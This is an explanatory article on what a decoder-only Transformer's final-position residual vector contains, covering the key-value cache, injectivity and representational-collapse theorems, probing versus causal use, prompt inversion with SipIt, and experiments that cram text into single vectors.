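# Is a prompt compressed into the final residual vector? What a language model's last position holds and how models use context

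## How a prompt reaches the last position, and three questions about what arrives

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A chatbot writes its answer by computing these probabilities, picking an item, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Most large models today are decoder-only Transformers. In this type of neural network, each word or word fragment has its own vector, a list of numbers that the network updates as it computes, and information travels only from earlier text to later text.

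When the model reaches the end of a prompt (the text a user supplies), it computes the probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) from a single vector, the one for the prompt's last token. That vector holds everything the model uses from the prompt to predict the next token, but not everything it uses to predict almost all later tokens.

### From three tokens to a next token

The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token occupies one position. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use the three-token prompt "refund order please", sent to a customer-support system. Their example model has vectors of only two numbers, so a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Real models work the same way with thousands of numbers per vector.

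A lookup table, the embedding, supplies a starting vector for each token. At this point the vector at "please" contains nothing about refunds or orders. It then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. Each position has its own. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at one position without any input from the others. Within a layer, only attention moves information between positions, so anything the vector at "please" contains about "refund" must have arrived that way. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the present one, so the best it can do is learn common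 pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

An attention step starts by multiplying each position's vector by learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and at all earlier ones. A closer match earns a larger weight, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In Hydari and Iqbal's example the query at "please" is (1, 0), and the rest looks like this:

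| Token | Key | Match with the query | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.31 | (0.1, 0.8) |
| order | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.44 | (0.9, 0.2) |
| please | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.25 | (0.3, 0.4) |

The matches are dot products. To get from matches to weights, the model divides each match by the square root of the key's length (here √2) and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive ones that add up to one. The average is then

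0.31 × (0.1, 0.8) + 0.44 × (0.9, 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.502, 0.436)

and the model feeds this result into the residual stream at "please", after one more learned matrix. Three quarters of the weight went to the other two tokens.

One average of this kind loses a lot of information, since many different sets of values would produce the same result. But a real layer runs dozens of attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the model has dozens of layers. The model also processes information at positions in the middle of the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, sketch how this works for "Michael Jordan plays". One head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers there merge the two names into a representation of the athlete and add what the model has learned about him, including that he plays basketball. A head in a later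 layer then carries the result to "plays", where it makes "basketball" a likely next token. So the last position receives information that has already been processed at earlier positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final-position vector by the unembedding, a learned matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the final-position vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the vocabulary has four entries. "Look up the order" scores 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0, so their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent.

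Nothing else enters that calculation. Apart from a rescaling of the vector, which most models apply just before the unembedding, the whole rule is

next-token probabilities = softmax(unembedding × final-position vector)

If two prompts produced exactly the same vector here, they would produce exactly the same next-token probabilities, however different their wording. Any detail of the prompt that affects those probabilities must therefore affect this vector. This part of the compression claim is exactly true, but the formula only requires the vector to contain enough to determine the next token's probabilities.

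It also holds only for the last layer's output. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a small correcting map for each layer of eight open models so that the unembedding could decode vectors from intermediate layers. With the correction, the token that the model would finally favour, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, already ranked first at about 20 per cent of positions after the earliest layers. Without it, the unembedding recovered almost nothing until the last stretch of layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why this is expected. Layers add their outputs to the stream, but each output depends on the stream in a non-linear way, so a middle-layer vector has no simple relation to the final scores. A claim about the final-position vector therefore has to specify the layer.

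### What the next token of the answer reads

Suppose the system picks "look up the order". That token joins the text as position four and gets an embedding. At every layer, the model compares the token's query with the keys of all four positions. The model kept the prompt's keys and values from the first pass in the key-value cache, so it does not need to process the prompt again. The cache grows by one entry per layer with each new token.

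In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that the cached keys and values are only fixed projections of the vectors that enter each layer. When they switched the cache off and recomputed everything from scratch, six models of up to 4 billion parameters generated the same 30 tokens as before. The cache therefore saves time but adds no information. However, it holds keys and values for every position. Qasim and colleagues show that, before the last layer, the vectors at all positions together determine the next-token probabilities, and no single vector has to be enough.

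The finished final-position vector is missing from this store. The last layer computes keys and values from its input, but no later layer exists to compute them from its output. The unembedding turns that output into probabilities, a token is chosen, and the model discards the vector. More generally, a layer in a standard Transformer can use earlier positions only through representations from lower layers, as *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) noted. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, count two channels between positions during generation. The first is attention, which lets a later position read an earlier position's vector from one layer down. The second is the chosen token, which carries information from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next. With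 a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this second channel carries at most about 17 bits per token.

So the vector that supposedly holds the compressed prompt passes at most 17 bits to the rest of the answer. But its earlier versions, from lower layers, leave keys and values in the cache, just as they do at every other position.

The dropped vector evidently holds results that later tokens could use, but ordinary models have no connection to carry them forward. Tirosh and colleagues cite work on questions that take two steps of recall, where a model sometimes completes the first step in too late a layer for the remaining layers to finish the second. Feeding the late vector back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of those failures. Tirosh and colleagues' own design, LIFT, passes the model's leading next-token probabilities forward along with the chosen token. They tested two-layer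 models on tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. An ordinary Transformer performed at chance on sequences of twelve or more rearrangements, even with eight times the training, while LIFT solved every twelve-step sequence.

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) treats the cache as the model's memory and the last layer's vector as a summary of the current step only. It proves that everything the model carries from a stretch of text into its continuation passes through the two together. The cache retains the basis of every earlier prediction, "rather than a single compressed summary of the past". The paper contrasts this with recurrent networks, an older family of models. The compression claim describes those networks fairly well, because they fold each new token into a fixed-size state and then predict from that state alone.

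Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gives a sense of the sizes. A copy of its configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has the same vector width and the same numbers of layers and heads for the 8B size; its 32 query heads share the 8 sets of keys and values to save memory. For each token the cache therefore holds

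2 (a key and a value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 = 65,536 numbers

or sixteen times as many as the final-position vector. A 1,000-token prompt fills it with about 65 million, a ratio of 16,000 to one. These figures measure storage, not information, since the text of the prompt fully determines both the vector and the cache. They do show how much more material the next answer token has within reach than one vector would offer.

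The ratio differs between models. At two bytes per number, Llama's cache takes 128 KiB per token, and Raschka's *kv cache calculations* gives the per-token size for many newer designs. Gemma 4 31B needs 850 KiB per token if it keeps every token. DeepSeek V4-Pro shares cache entries among groups of tokens, and the part of its cache that grows with the text comes to under 10 KiB per token. xLSTM 7B has no attention layers and no growing cache. It keeps only a recurrent state of fixed size, so it does compress the prompt, though into that state rather than the final-position vector.

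Suppose a customer gives an order number and asks for a refund, and the answer opens with "Sure". The final-position vector doesn't have to contain any information about the order number to produce that word. Ten tokens later, when the answer has to repeat the number, the model uses a different final-position vector, built with new queries over the same cache. A 200-token answer uses 200 such vectors. The model can still read the digits from the cache, though the prompt's influence on the answer can weaken as the answer grows.

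### Distinct, decodable, used

This leaves open what the vector at the end of the prompt contains. The claim that the prompt is compressed into this vector can mean three things, and people can easily mistake evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

Saying that a prompt is compressed into the final residual vector can mean three things. It can mean that every prompt produces a different vector. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective, and a theorem shows that this is almost always true of idealised models with exact arithmetic. It can mean that properties of the prompt, such as its topic, language or words, can be decoded from the vector alone. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Or it can mean that the model causally uses the information, so that changing it in the vector would change the output.

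The answers to the three questions can differ, as a handwritten shopping list shows. The list is distinct, since no two handwritten lists are identical down to the last stroke. Its writer is decodable, since a handwriting examiner could probably tell which member of the household wrote it. But the shopper doesn't use that information and buys milk and eggs whoever wrote the list. If the writer had slept badly, some stroke may have come out differently, yet no examiner could tell the cause from the list. The word "please" in the support prompt may be like the writer's identity. It very likely changes the final-position vector, and a probe might well detect politeness there, but the system looks up the order either way.

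If two prompts produced the same vector, no decoder could tell them apart, so decoding requires a difference. But a difference doesn't guarantee successful decoding, because it may be too small or too tangled for any decoder that people can train. Successful decoding also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the distinction between information that is merely represented and information that later computation uses as a principle for the whole field. It recommends removing or changing the information to see whether anything downstream changes.

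The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses also appears at the last layer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials in which a model had to report a value in a setting with competing variables and picked the wrong one. A linear probe on the final layer's residual stream still found the correct value 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate of chance, even though the unembedding favoured another token. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method, amnesic probing, which tests for the same gap by deleting what a probe has found and then measuring the model's behaviour. With this method, how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's task depended on it.

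*From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures how much information about the correct next token the residual stream holds at each layer, and how much of it the model uses. The first score is how well a trained linear probe predicts the token from the residual stream, compared with a baseline that has no access to the stream. This is only a lower bound, because a more powerful probe might find more. The second score is how much the model's own unembedding extracts from the same vector. This is a narrow notion of use, because later layers can use a middle-layer vector in ways that applying the unembedding early would miss.

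Probes can also err in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, using activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. At the last layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors had no effect. In the middle layers, probes recovered little of the count from those positions, but swapping the vectors there changed the model's answer. Patching shows that a vector matters, but not what in the vector causes the effect.

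## Theorems on whether one vector can tell all prompts apart

Two theorems address whether different prompts produce different last-layer vectors at the last position. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proves that they almost surely do. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the vectors for certain different prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. The results are compatible because two vectors can differ and still be too close for the difference to matter.

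### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the entries of the embedding table and the attention matrices. Before training, developers set them at random. Nikolaou and colleagues hold two different prompts s and t fixed and ask for which parameters θ they collide, that is, produce the same final-position vector. With r(s; θ) for the vector that the model computes from s, the squared distance between the two vectors is

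h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖²

and a collision occurs exactly where h is zero.

Every operation in their model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series gives its exact values near each point. These operations include matrix products, the exponentials in softmax and the square root used to rescale vectors. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so h is real-analytic too.

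Unless a real-analytic function is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set of measure zero, which has no area in two dimensions and no volume in higher dimensions. For example, y − x² is zero only along a curve. Parameters drawn at random from a bell curve, or from any other distribution with a density, have zero probability of landing in such a set.

The remaining step is to show that h is not zero everywhere, which requires only one choice of parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set every layer to add nothing, so the final-position vector is the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position. They then choose embeddings and position vectors that make this sum different for the two prompts.

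The harder case is a pair like "refund order please" and "cancel order please", which have the same length and end in the same token. For this case, the proof uses one attention head in which "please" attends almost entirely to the first position. The head copies a number that is large for "refund" and zero for "cancel", and the other layers don't change the result. This model would not be useful in practice, but its existence shows that h is not zero everywhere.

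A finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow only finitely many pairs of prompts. Each pair has probability zero of colliding, and these probabilities sum to zero, so a randomly initialised model almost surely has no collisions.

Training could in principle undo this. Each step of gradient descent, the basic training method, changes the parameters by

new θ = θ − η × gradient of the loss

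where η is the step size and the loss measures how badly the model predicted the training text. If a step could flatten a whole region of parameter space onto a thin surface, it could flatten it onto the collisions. The Jacobian determinant of the step measures how much it stretches or shrinks small volumes, and flattening requires a determinant of zero. This determinant is also real-analytic, so again one example is enough to show that it is zero almost nowhere. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it with all parameters set to zero. From the eigenvalues they derive, it comes to

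(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

where d is the number of entries in a vector and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution the model should have predicted. The length of w is always below 1, and the theorem assumes a step size between 0 and 1, so the determinant is positive. The starting points that one step would carry into a collision therefore have measure zero themselves. The argument applies again at every later step, for any finite number of steps and any choice of training examples.

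The result goes further than an earlier theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which covered untrained models and the vectors at all positions taken together. Under that theorem, two prompts could still have the same vector at the last position.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from the vector to the next-token probabilities, which also almost surely differ between different prompts. Two prompts can still get the same answer, because choosing a token discards the difference. If one prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.9731 and another 0.9732, the chatbot will usually write "yes" to both. Matching answers therefore don't disprove the theorem. According to a blog commentary that shares its title with the paper *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of users on X posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly did.

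### What the proof does not cover

The theorem requires vectors of at least four numbers, however long the prompt is. By the same proof, a model with four numbers per vector would distinguish every possible prompt of a million tokens. This is possible because exact real numbers have infinitely many digits, so two vectors can be distinct even if they first differ arbitrarily far past the decimal point. The theorem therefore does not measure how much a vector of realistic precision can hold, which depends on how many states the vector can take.

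Real models use numbers of limited precision, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* lists among the caveats that its extension inherits. This limit affects the parameters as well as the vectors. A computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and a finite set has measure zero. Because the theorem allows exceptions on a set of measure zero, it cannot rule out that a particular stored model is one of them. The theorem suggests that any collision would be a coincidence, but only testing can show whether a given model has one.

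The blog commentary points out that ReLU and quantisation are not analytic. ReLU, an older activation function (the non-linear step inside the feed-forward part), has a sharp corner, and quantisation rounds a model's numbers to save memory. The commentary concludes that models using either will not be injective. That is too strong, since a model outside the theorem's assumptions may still have no collisions. In an appendix to the latest version of their paper, Nikolaou and colleagues check the activation functions of modern language models and find that these functions satisfy the analyticity assumption.

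The proof is also limited to plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train large models with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the result to smooth training paths in general, provided the optimiser meets a condition that rules out flattening.

The assumption about positions matters more, because without it exact collisions can occur. The model in the proof adds a learned vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Gemma instead use rotary encoding, which changes queries and keys according to position but does not change the values. If such a model receives the prompts "1" and "1 1 1" with nothing before them, every token has the same value vector in the first layer. Attention takes a weighted average of these identical vectors, which is the same vector whatever the weights. All positions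 therefore leave the layer with identical vectors, and the same happens in every later layer. The two prompts end in exactly the same vector for every choice of parameters, so h is zero everywhere and no separating example exists.

Llama and Gemma inputs normally begin with a special start token, which breaks this symmetry. Barbero and colleagues prove a similar result for a Transformer with no position information in which every token can also attend to later ones. Such a model's representations depend only on the proportions of different tokens, so it represents "10" and "1100" identically and cannot count.

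Collisions are also easy to build on purpose. If two vocabulary items have the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves the final vector unchanged. Nikolaou and colleagues give this example and note that random initialisation has probability zero of producing it.

### The search for collisions

To test trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a large mixed collection of text. They compared the final-position vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, and counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found none in any model at any layer. The smallest distances between any two prompts were:

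| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B, 4-bit weights) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Even the smallest value is a thousand times the threshold. The distances grow with depth in all six models, though this may be partly because residual stream vectors tend to get larger as layers add to them. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance rises with prompt length for short prompts and then levels off.

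Five billion pairs is a tiny sample, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts, which make about 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added a more focused test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest to those of other prompts, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. For Gemma, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collision.

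That number is ten times the 34 billion token pairs possible with Gemma's vocabulary, so the two prompts in each pair seem to have differed only in their last token. Such a difference is the easiest to preserve because it is already at the final position, whereas an earlier difference has to reach that position through attention. The blog commentary calls the collision test "not very significant" because it is not truly exhaustive and its threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but considers it a good sanity check. That seems fair. The test indicates that collisions between ordinary texts are very unlikely, but random samples of ordinary text rarely contain two long prompts that differ in a single early or repeated token.

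Nikolaou and colleagues also rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. They write that rounding more than doubled the smallest distance. Their figures show this for 8-bit weights, but for 4-bit weights only in Phi-4-mini. With 4-bit weights, the distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, so this test does not show what happens when the vectors themselves are rounded to a few digits.

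### SipIt recovers the prompt from all positions

The word "invertible" in the paper's title refers to SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the model's internal vectors. SipIt needs the vectors from every position at some layer, not just the one at the final position.

SipIt relies on the fact that no position receives information from later tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three letters, a, b and c, and the prompt "a b":

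1. The vector at position one depends only on the first letter. SipIt runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares the results with the observed vector. Only "a" matches.
2. The first letter is now known. SipIt runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the vectors at position two. Only "a b" matches.

For a prompt of T tokens, the number of trials is at most T times the vocabulary size. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random tokens, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took about 65 minutes. HardPrompts, an earlier method that searches for a prompt with gradients, took 102 minutes and recovered none.

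The method tolerates some noise, because the correct token remains the nearest match as long as the observed vector is off by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. When the models' weights were rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all fifty 10-token prompts from both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on average tried less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary at each position.

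This step-by-step search isn't possible with only the last vector. In the three-letter example, SipIt needs at most 3 + 3 = 6 trials, while a search from the last vector has to consider all 3 × 3 = 9 two-letter prompts. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, SipIt needs at most about a million trials, while there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last vector is possible in principle, but that designing an efficient algorithm for it is "nontrivial and left to future work". Other researchers have trained models to reconstruct prompts, but the results are not guaranteed to be exact.

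Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states are "the prompt in disguise" and that systems storing them should follow the same data-protection rules as systems that store the text. SipIt supports this argument when the vectors at all positions are exposed, for instance through a leaked key-value cache. Nikolaou and colleagues also argue that when a probe fails to find something in the last vector, the information cannot be missing. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the information may still be impractical to read. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), which builds on the theorem, also treats a hidden state as a lossless copy of the input in practice. But it says that how the recoverable information relates to the directions in the vector that the model uses for prediction is an open problem.

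### How a long prompt can hide a difference

Two vectors can differ in theory but match in a computer. For example, suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, where the token "1" has the value 1 and the token "0" has the value 0. The average is exactly 1 for the prompt "1 1 … 1" and 1 − 1/n for "0 1 … 1", which has a single zero at the start.

Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Just below 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so anything within 1/512 of 1 becomes 1:

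| Length n | Exact average with one zero | Average in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9883 |
| 511 | 0.99804 | 0.9961 |
| 512 | 0.99805 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 |

The head produces the same output for both prompts from 512 tokens on. With 32-bit numbers, this would happen only at about 33.5 million tokens.

Attention can also be uneven. If the head gives "0" a score of 10 and each "1" a score of 0, the single zero receives 98 per cent of the weight at 512 tokens, and its share falls to 1/512 only at about 11 million tokens. But as long as attention scores have an upper limit, enough other tokens will outweigh it. How the model represents the difference also matters. If "0" had the value 1 and "1" the value 0, the averages would be 1/n and 0, which bfloat16 can distinguish because its precision is relative to a number's size. Rounding removes a small difference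 when it is added to a large shared value, as may happen when the head's output joins the residual stream.

Barbero and colleagues call the general effect representational collapse. Their theorem compares a prompt with the same prompt plus one repetition of its last token, such as n ones with n + 1 ones. Both end in the same token, so the residual stream at the last position starts out the same. Adding one token to a long prompt barely changes the attention weights on the other tokens, and the extra token's weight shrinks as the prompt grows. The layer's outputs for the two prompts therefore converge. Each layer turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, so the final vectors converge too.

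The theorem assumes that the influence of position fades with distance, which Barbero and colleagues acknowledge may not always hold for rotary encoding. To test it, they fed random data through a single untrained attention layer with four treatments of position, and the vectors converged in every case. But not all long prompts collapse. Barbero and colleagues also show that if one prompt's attention scores run 1, 0, 1, 0 and another's run 0, 1, 0, 1, the total difference between the weights stays at about 0.92, on a scale where the maximum is 2.

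Barbero and colleagues measured this effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the ones in a string of ones and compared the last layer's vectors for two strings that differed in length by one digit. At around 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was already close to the limit of machine precision. With random digits, the difference also shrank as the strings got longer, but more slowly. When the model had to copy a string of ones, the vectors again converged, but adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

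If the two vectors become identical, so do the next-token probabilities, and the model cannot reliably count both strings correctly. Barbero and colleagues conclude that counting becomes impossible for some prompts at finite precision, however well the model has learned the task.

### Over-squashing, and the tests on Gemini 1.5

Besides representational collapse, which concerns pairs of prompts, Barbero and colleagues examined how strongly a single input token can influence the final-position vector. They derived an upper limit on this influence by adding up all the routes from that token to the last position, each weighted by the attention weights along it. At each layer, information can stay at its position or move to a later one.

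In a three-layer model with five tokens, the first token has 15 routes to the last position, and the others have 10, 6, 3 and 1. The last token has only one because its information can only stay where it is. Information from early tokens therefore has more chances to reach the last position, while information from late tokens depends more on the model having learned to attend to recent text. The loss of influence when many tokens share such a bottleneck is called over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks.

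The derivation treats attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they depend on the text. It gives an upper limit on a token's influence, so it can prove that the influence is small but not that it is large. Barbero and colleagues show that in an extreme case with unlimited layers, the final vector would depend on the first token alone, but they add that many mechanisms in real models prevent this.

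They tested the practical effects on Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. One task asked it to name the last digit of "1 … 1 0", a string of ones that ends in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to wrongly answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and it had to name the first digit. Alternating ones and zeros also helped, as did telling the model that the digit was not necessarily a one and to check carefully.

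The hint improved the model's answers without revealing them, so the zero must still have been available at its own position, and the different wording changed how much of it reached the last position. Because the question came after the digits in this test, the prompt ended in the same words whether the string ended in zero or one, and the digit could influence the answer only through attention. A further test put the question before the digits, and the model eventually failed there too.

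Gemini 1.5 also had trouble counting. Barbero and colleagues asked it to add up a row of ones, to count the ones in a string of ones or a mixture of ones and zeros, and to count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Accuracy fell quickly with length, including when the prompt asked the model to work step by step. For long rows of ones, by far the most common answer was 100. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was estimating from a rough sense of length rather than counting.

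These results are from 2024, and Google has since replaced the model, so they are not evidence of how well current models copy or count. The theorem still applies to any later model that meets its assumptions, but it does not give the length at which problems begin. That length depends on the model's weights, its precision and how it splits digits into tokens. Design changes can also help. Barbero and colleagues point to Gemma 2, which limits some of its attention to a window of nearby tokens, so the weight is spread over fewer tokens. A model that can run code does not have to count with attention, although it must still copy the text into the program correctly.

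### How both theorems can be true

The toy example satisfies both theorems. The difference of 1/n is never zero, as Nikolaou and colleagues' result would suggest, and it approaches zero as n grows, as in Barbero and colleagues' result.

Nikolaou and colleagues fix a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts and the smallest distance between their vectors is above zero. Their theorem does not give the size of that distance. Barbero and colleagues let the length grow without limit. Raising the maximum length adds new pairs, so the smallest distance can only stay the same or fall, and at any given precision it may become too small for the computer to represent.

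*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* directly tests that last step in Llama 3 and Qwen models, using large sets of prompts and rounding the vectors rather than the weights. There were no exact collisions at full precision or with 8-bit vectors. Rounding the same vectors to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers.

The collision search's threshold of 10⁻⁶ can be misleading, because vectors much farther apart than that may still become identical at the precision many models use. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B's first layer was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold. If that difference were spread evenly over the vector's 4,096 numbers, each would differ by about 0.000016. For any number larger than about 0.004, that is less than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values. The pair would not necessarily collide, since the difference may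 be concentrated in a few numbers and survive rounding.

The two groups also tested very different prompts. Pairs of passages from Wikipedia or a code repository differ in hundreds of tokens, and their vectors stay well apart. For long repetitive strings that differ in one token, the distance between the vectors in Gemma 7B almost disappeared. The final-position vector is therefore very probably unique for most everyday prompts, but this is less certain when the only change is one digit in a long, uniform table.

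Two vectors can also differ too little to matter, even before rounding makes them equal. The unembedding and softmax turn a tiny difference in the vector into a tiny difference in the probabilities, and the most likely token usually stays the same. The zero in "0 1 … 1" remains in the cache even if the vectors at the last position become nearly or exactly equal, so a later token may still attend to it.

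## How much text one vector can be made to hold

The injectivity theorem assumes unlimited precision, but Llama-3.1-8B's final-position vector has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each total 65,536 bits. At most 2^65,536 prompts can therefore have different vectors.

The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and it takes log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits, to specify one of them. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, turn this into an upper limit on the number of arbitrary tokens that one vector can encode:

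number of tokens ≤ (numbers in the vector × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size)

For Llama-3.1-8B the limit is about 3,860 tokens. Beyond that length there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector, regardless of training. We can't tell from the limit which prompts share one, and nearly all sequences of that length are gibberish that nobody would type. We also can't tell whether a model can get close to it.

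### Predictable text needs fewer bits

A token that nobody can predict takes seventeen bits to encode. Ordinary text takes fewer bits per token if the reader has a good language model. A code based on the model's predictions needs only log₂(1/p) bits for a token, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "America" a probability of 99 per cent after "the United States of", the word takes about 0.015 bits. A token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The sum over all tokens is the text's cross-entropy.

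Kuratov and colleagues measured the effect with arithmetic coding, a standard method that uses predictions to compress text. With predictions from Pythia-160M, a small open research model, the method shrank passages from books to about a seventh of their size, but random words only to about a third.

A vector could therefore hold much more than 3,860 tokens of ordinary prose, as long as the model reading it can fill in the predictable part. The measurements in *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) work out to about 3 bits per token for Llama-3.1-8B on old books. At that rate, 65,536 bits would hold more than 21,000 tokens.

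### Searching for a vector that reproduces a text

To find out how much of this room a model can use, Kuratov and colleagues took trained models and froze their parameters. For each text, they searched for a single vector that would make the model reproduce it. The vector goes in front of the text, as if it were the embedding of an extra token:

1. The vector starts out as random numbers.
2. The model processes the vector and the text, and at each position it gives some probability to the token that actually comes next.
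3. Gradient descent changes the vector, and nothing else, to raise these probabilities.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model ranks every correct token first, or for at most 5,000 rounds.

The search starts from scratch for every text. For larger models it took 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

The texts were passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and random words. A length counted as recoverable if the model got more than 99 per cent of the tokens right. Information gain in the table is the number of bits by which the vector reduced the text's cross-entropy.

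| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Information gain on books (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 128 | 141 | 740 |
| OPT-1.3B | 128 | 116 | 713 |
| OLMo-1B | 384 | 249 | 1,901 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 512 | 288 | 1,600 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 |
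| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 |

The size of the vector doesn't explain these differences. Pythia-1.4B, OPT, OLMo, Mamba and Llama-3.2-1B all have vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet the longest passage one vector can hold ranges from 128 to 512 tokens across these models. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that the quality of training matters. Mamba has no attention layers, so the ability to hold a passage in one vector isn't specific to Transformers.

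A given model's limit depends on the text's cross-entropy rather than its length. Llama-3.1-8B could recover book passages twice as long as random texts, but the information gain was similar, at 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. The fan fiction was too recent for the models to have seen in training, so memorised books can't explain the result. A model can reproduce a text perfectly if the text's cross-entropy is below the model's limit. Above the limit, the vector still removes roughly the same number of bits, but the rest of the uncertainty remains. The pattern is less consistent for the Pythia models, which gained more bits on random words than on books.

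Even the best of these vectors uses only about 7 per cent of its 65,536 bits, and as a file it takes up more space than the plain text it reproduces. The amount of text that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also found vectors that make an unchanged model write out a given text.

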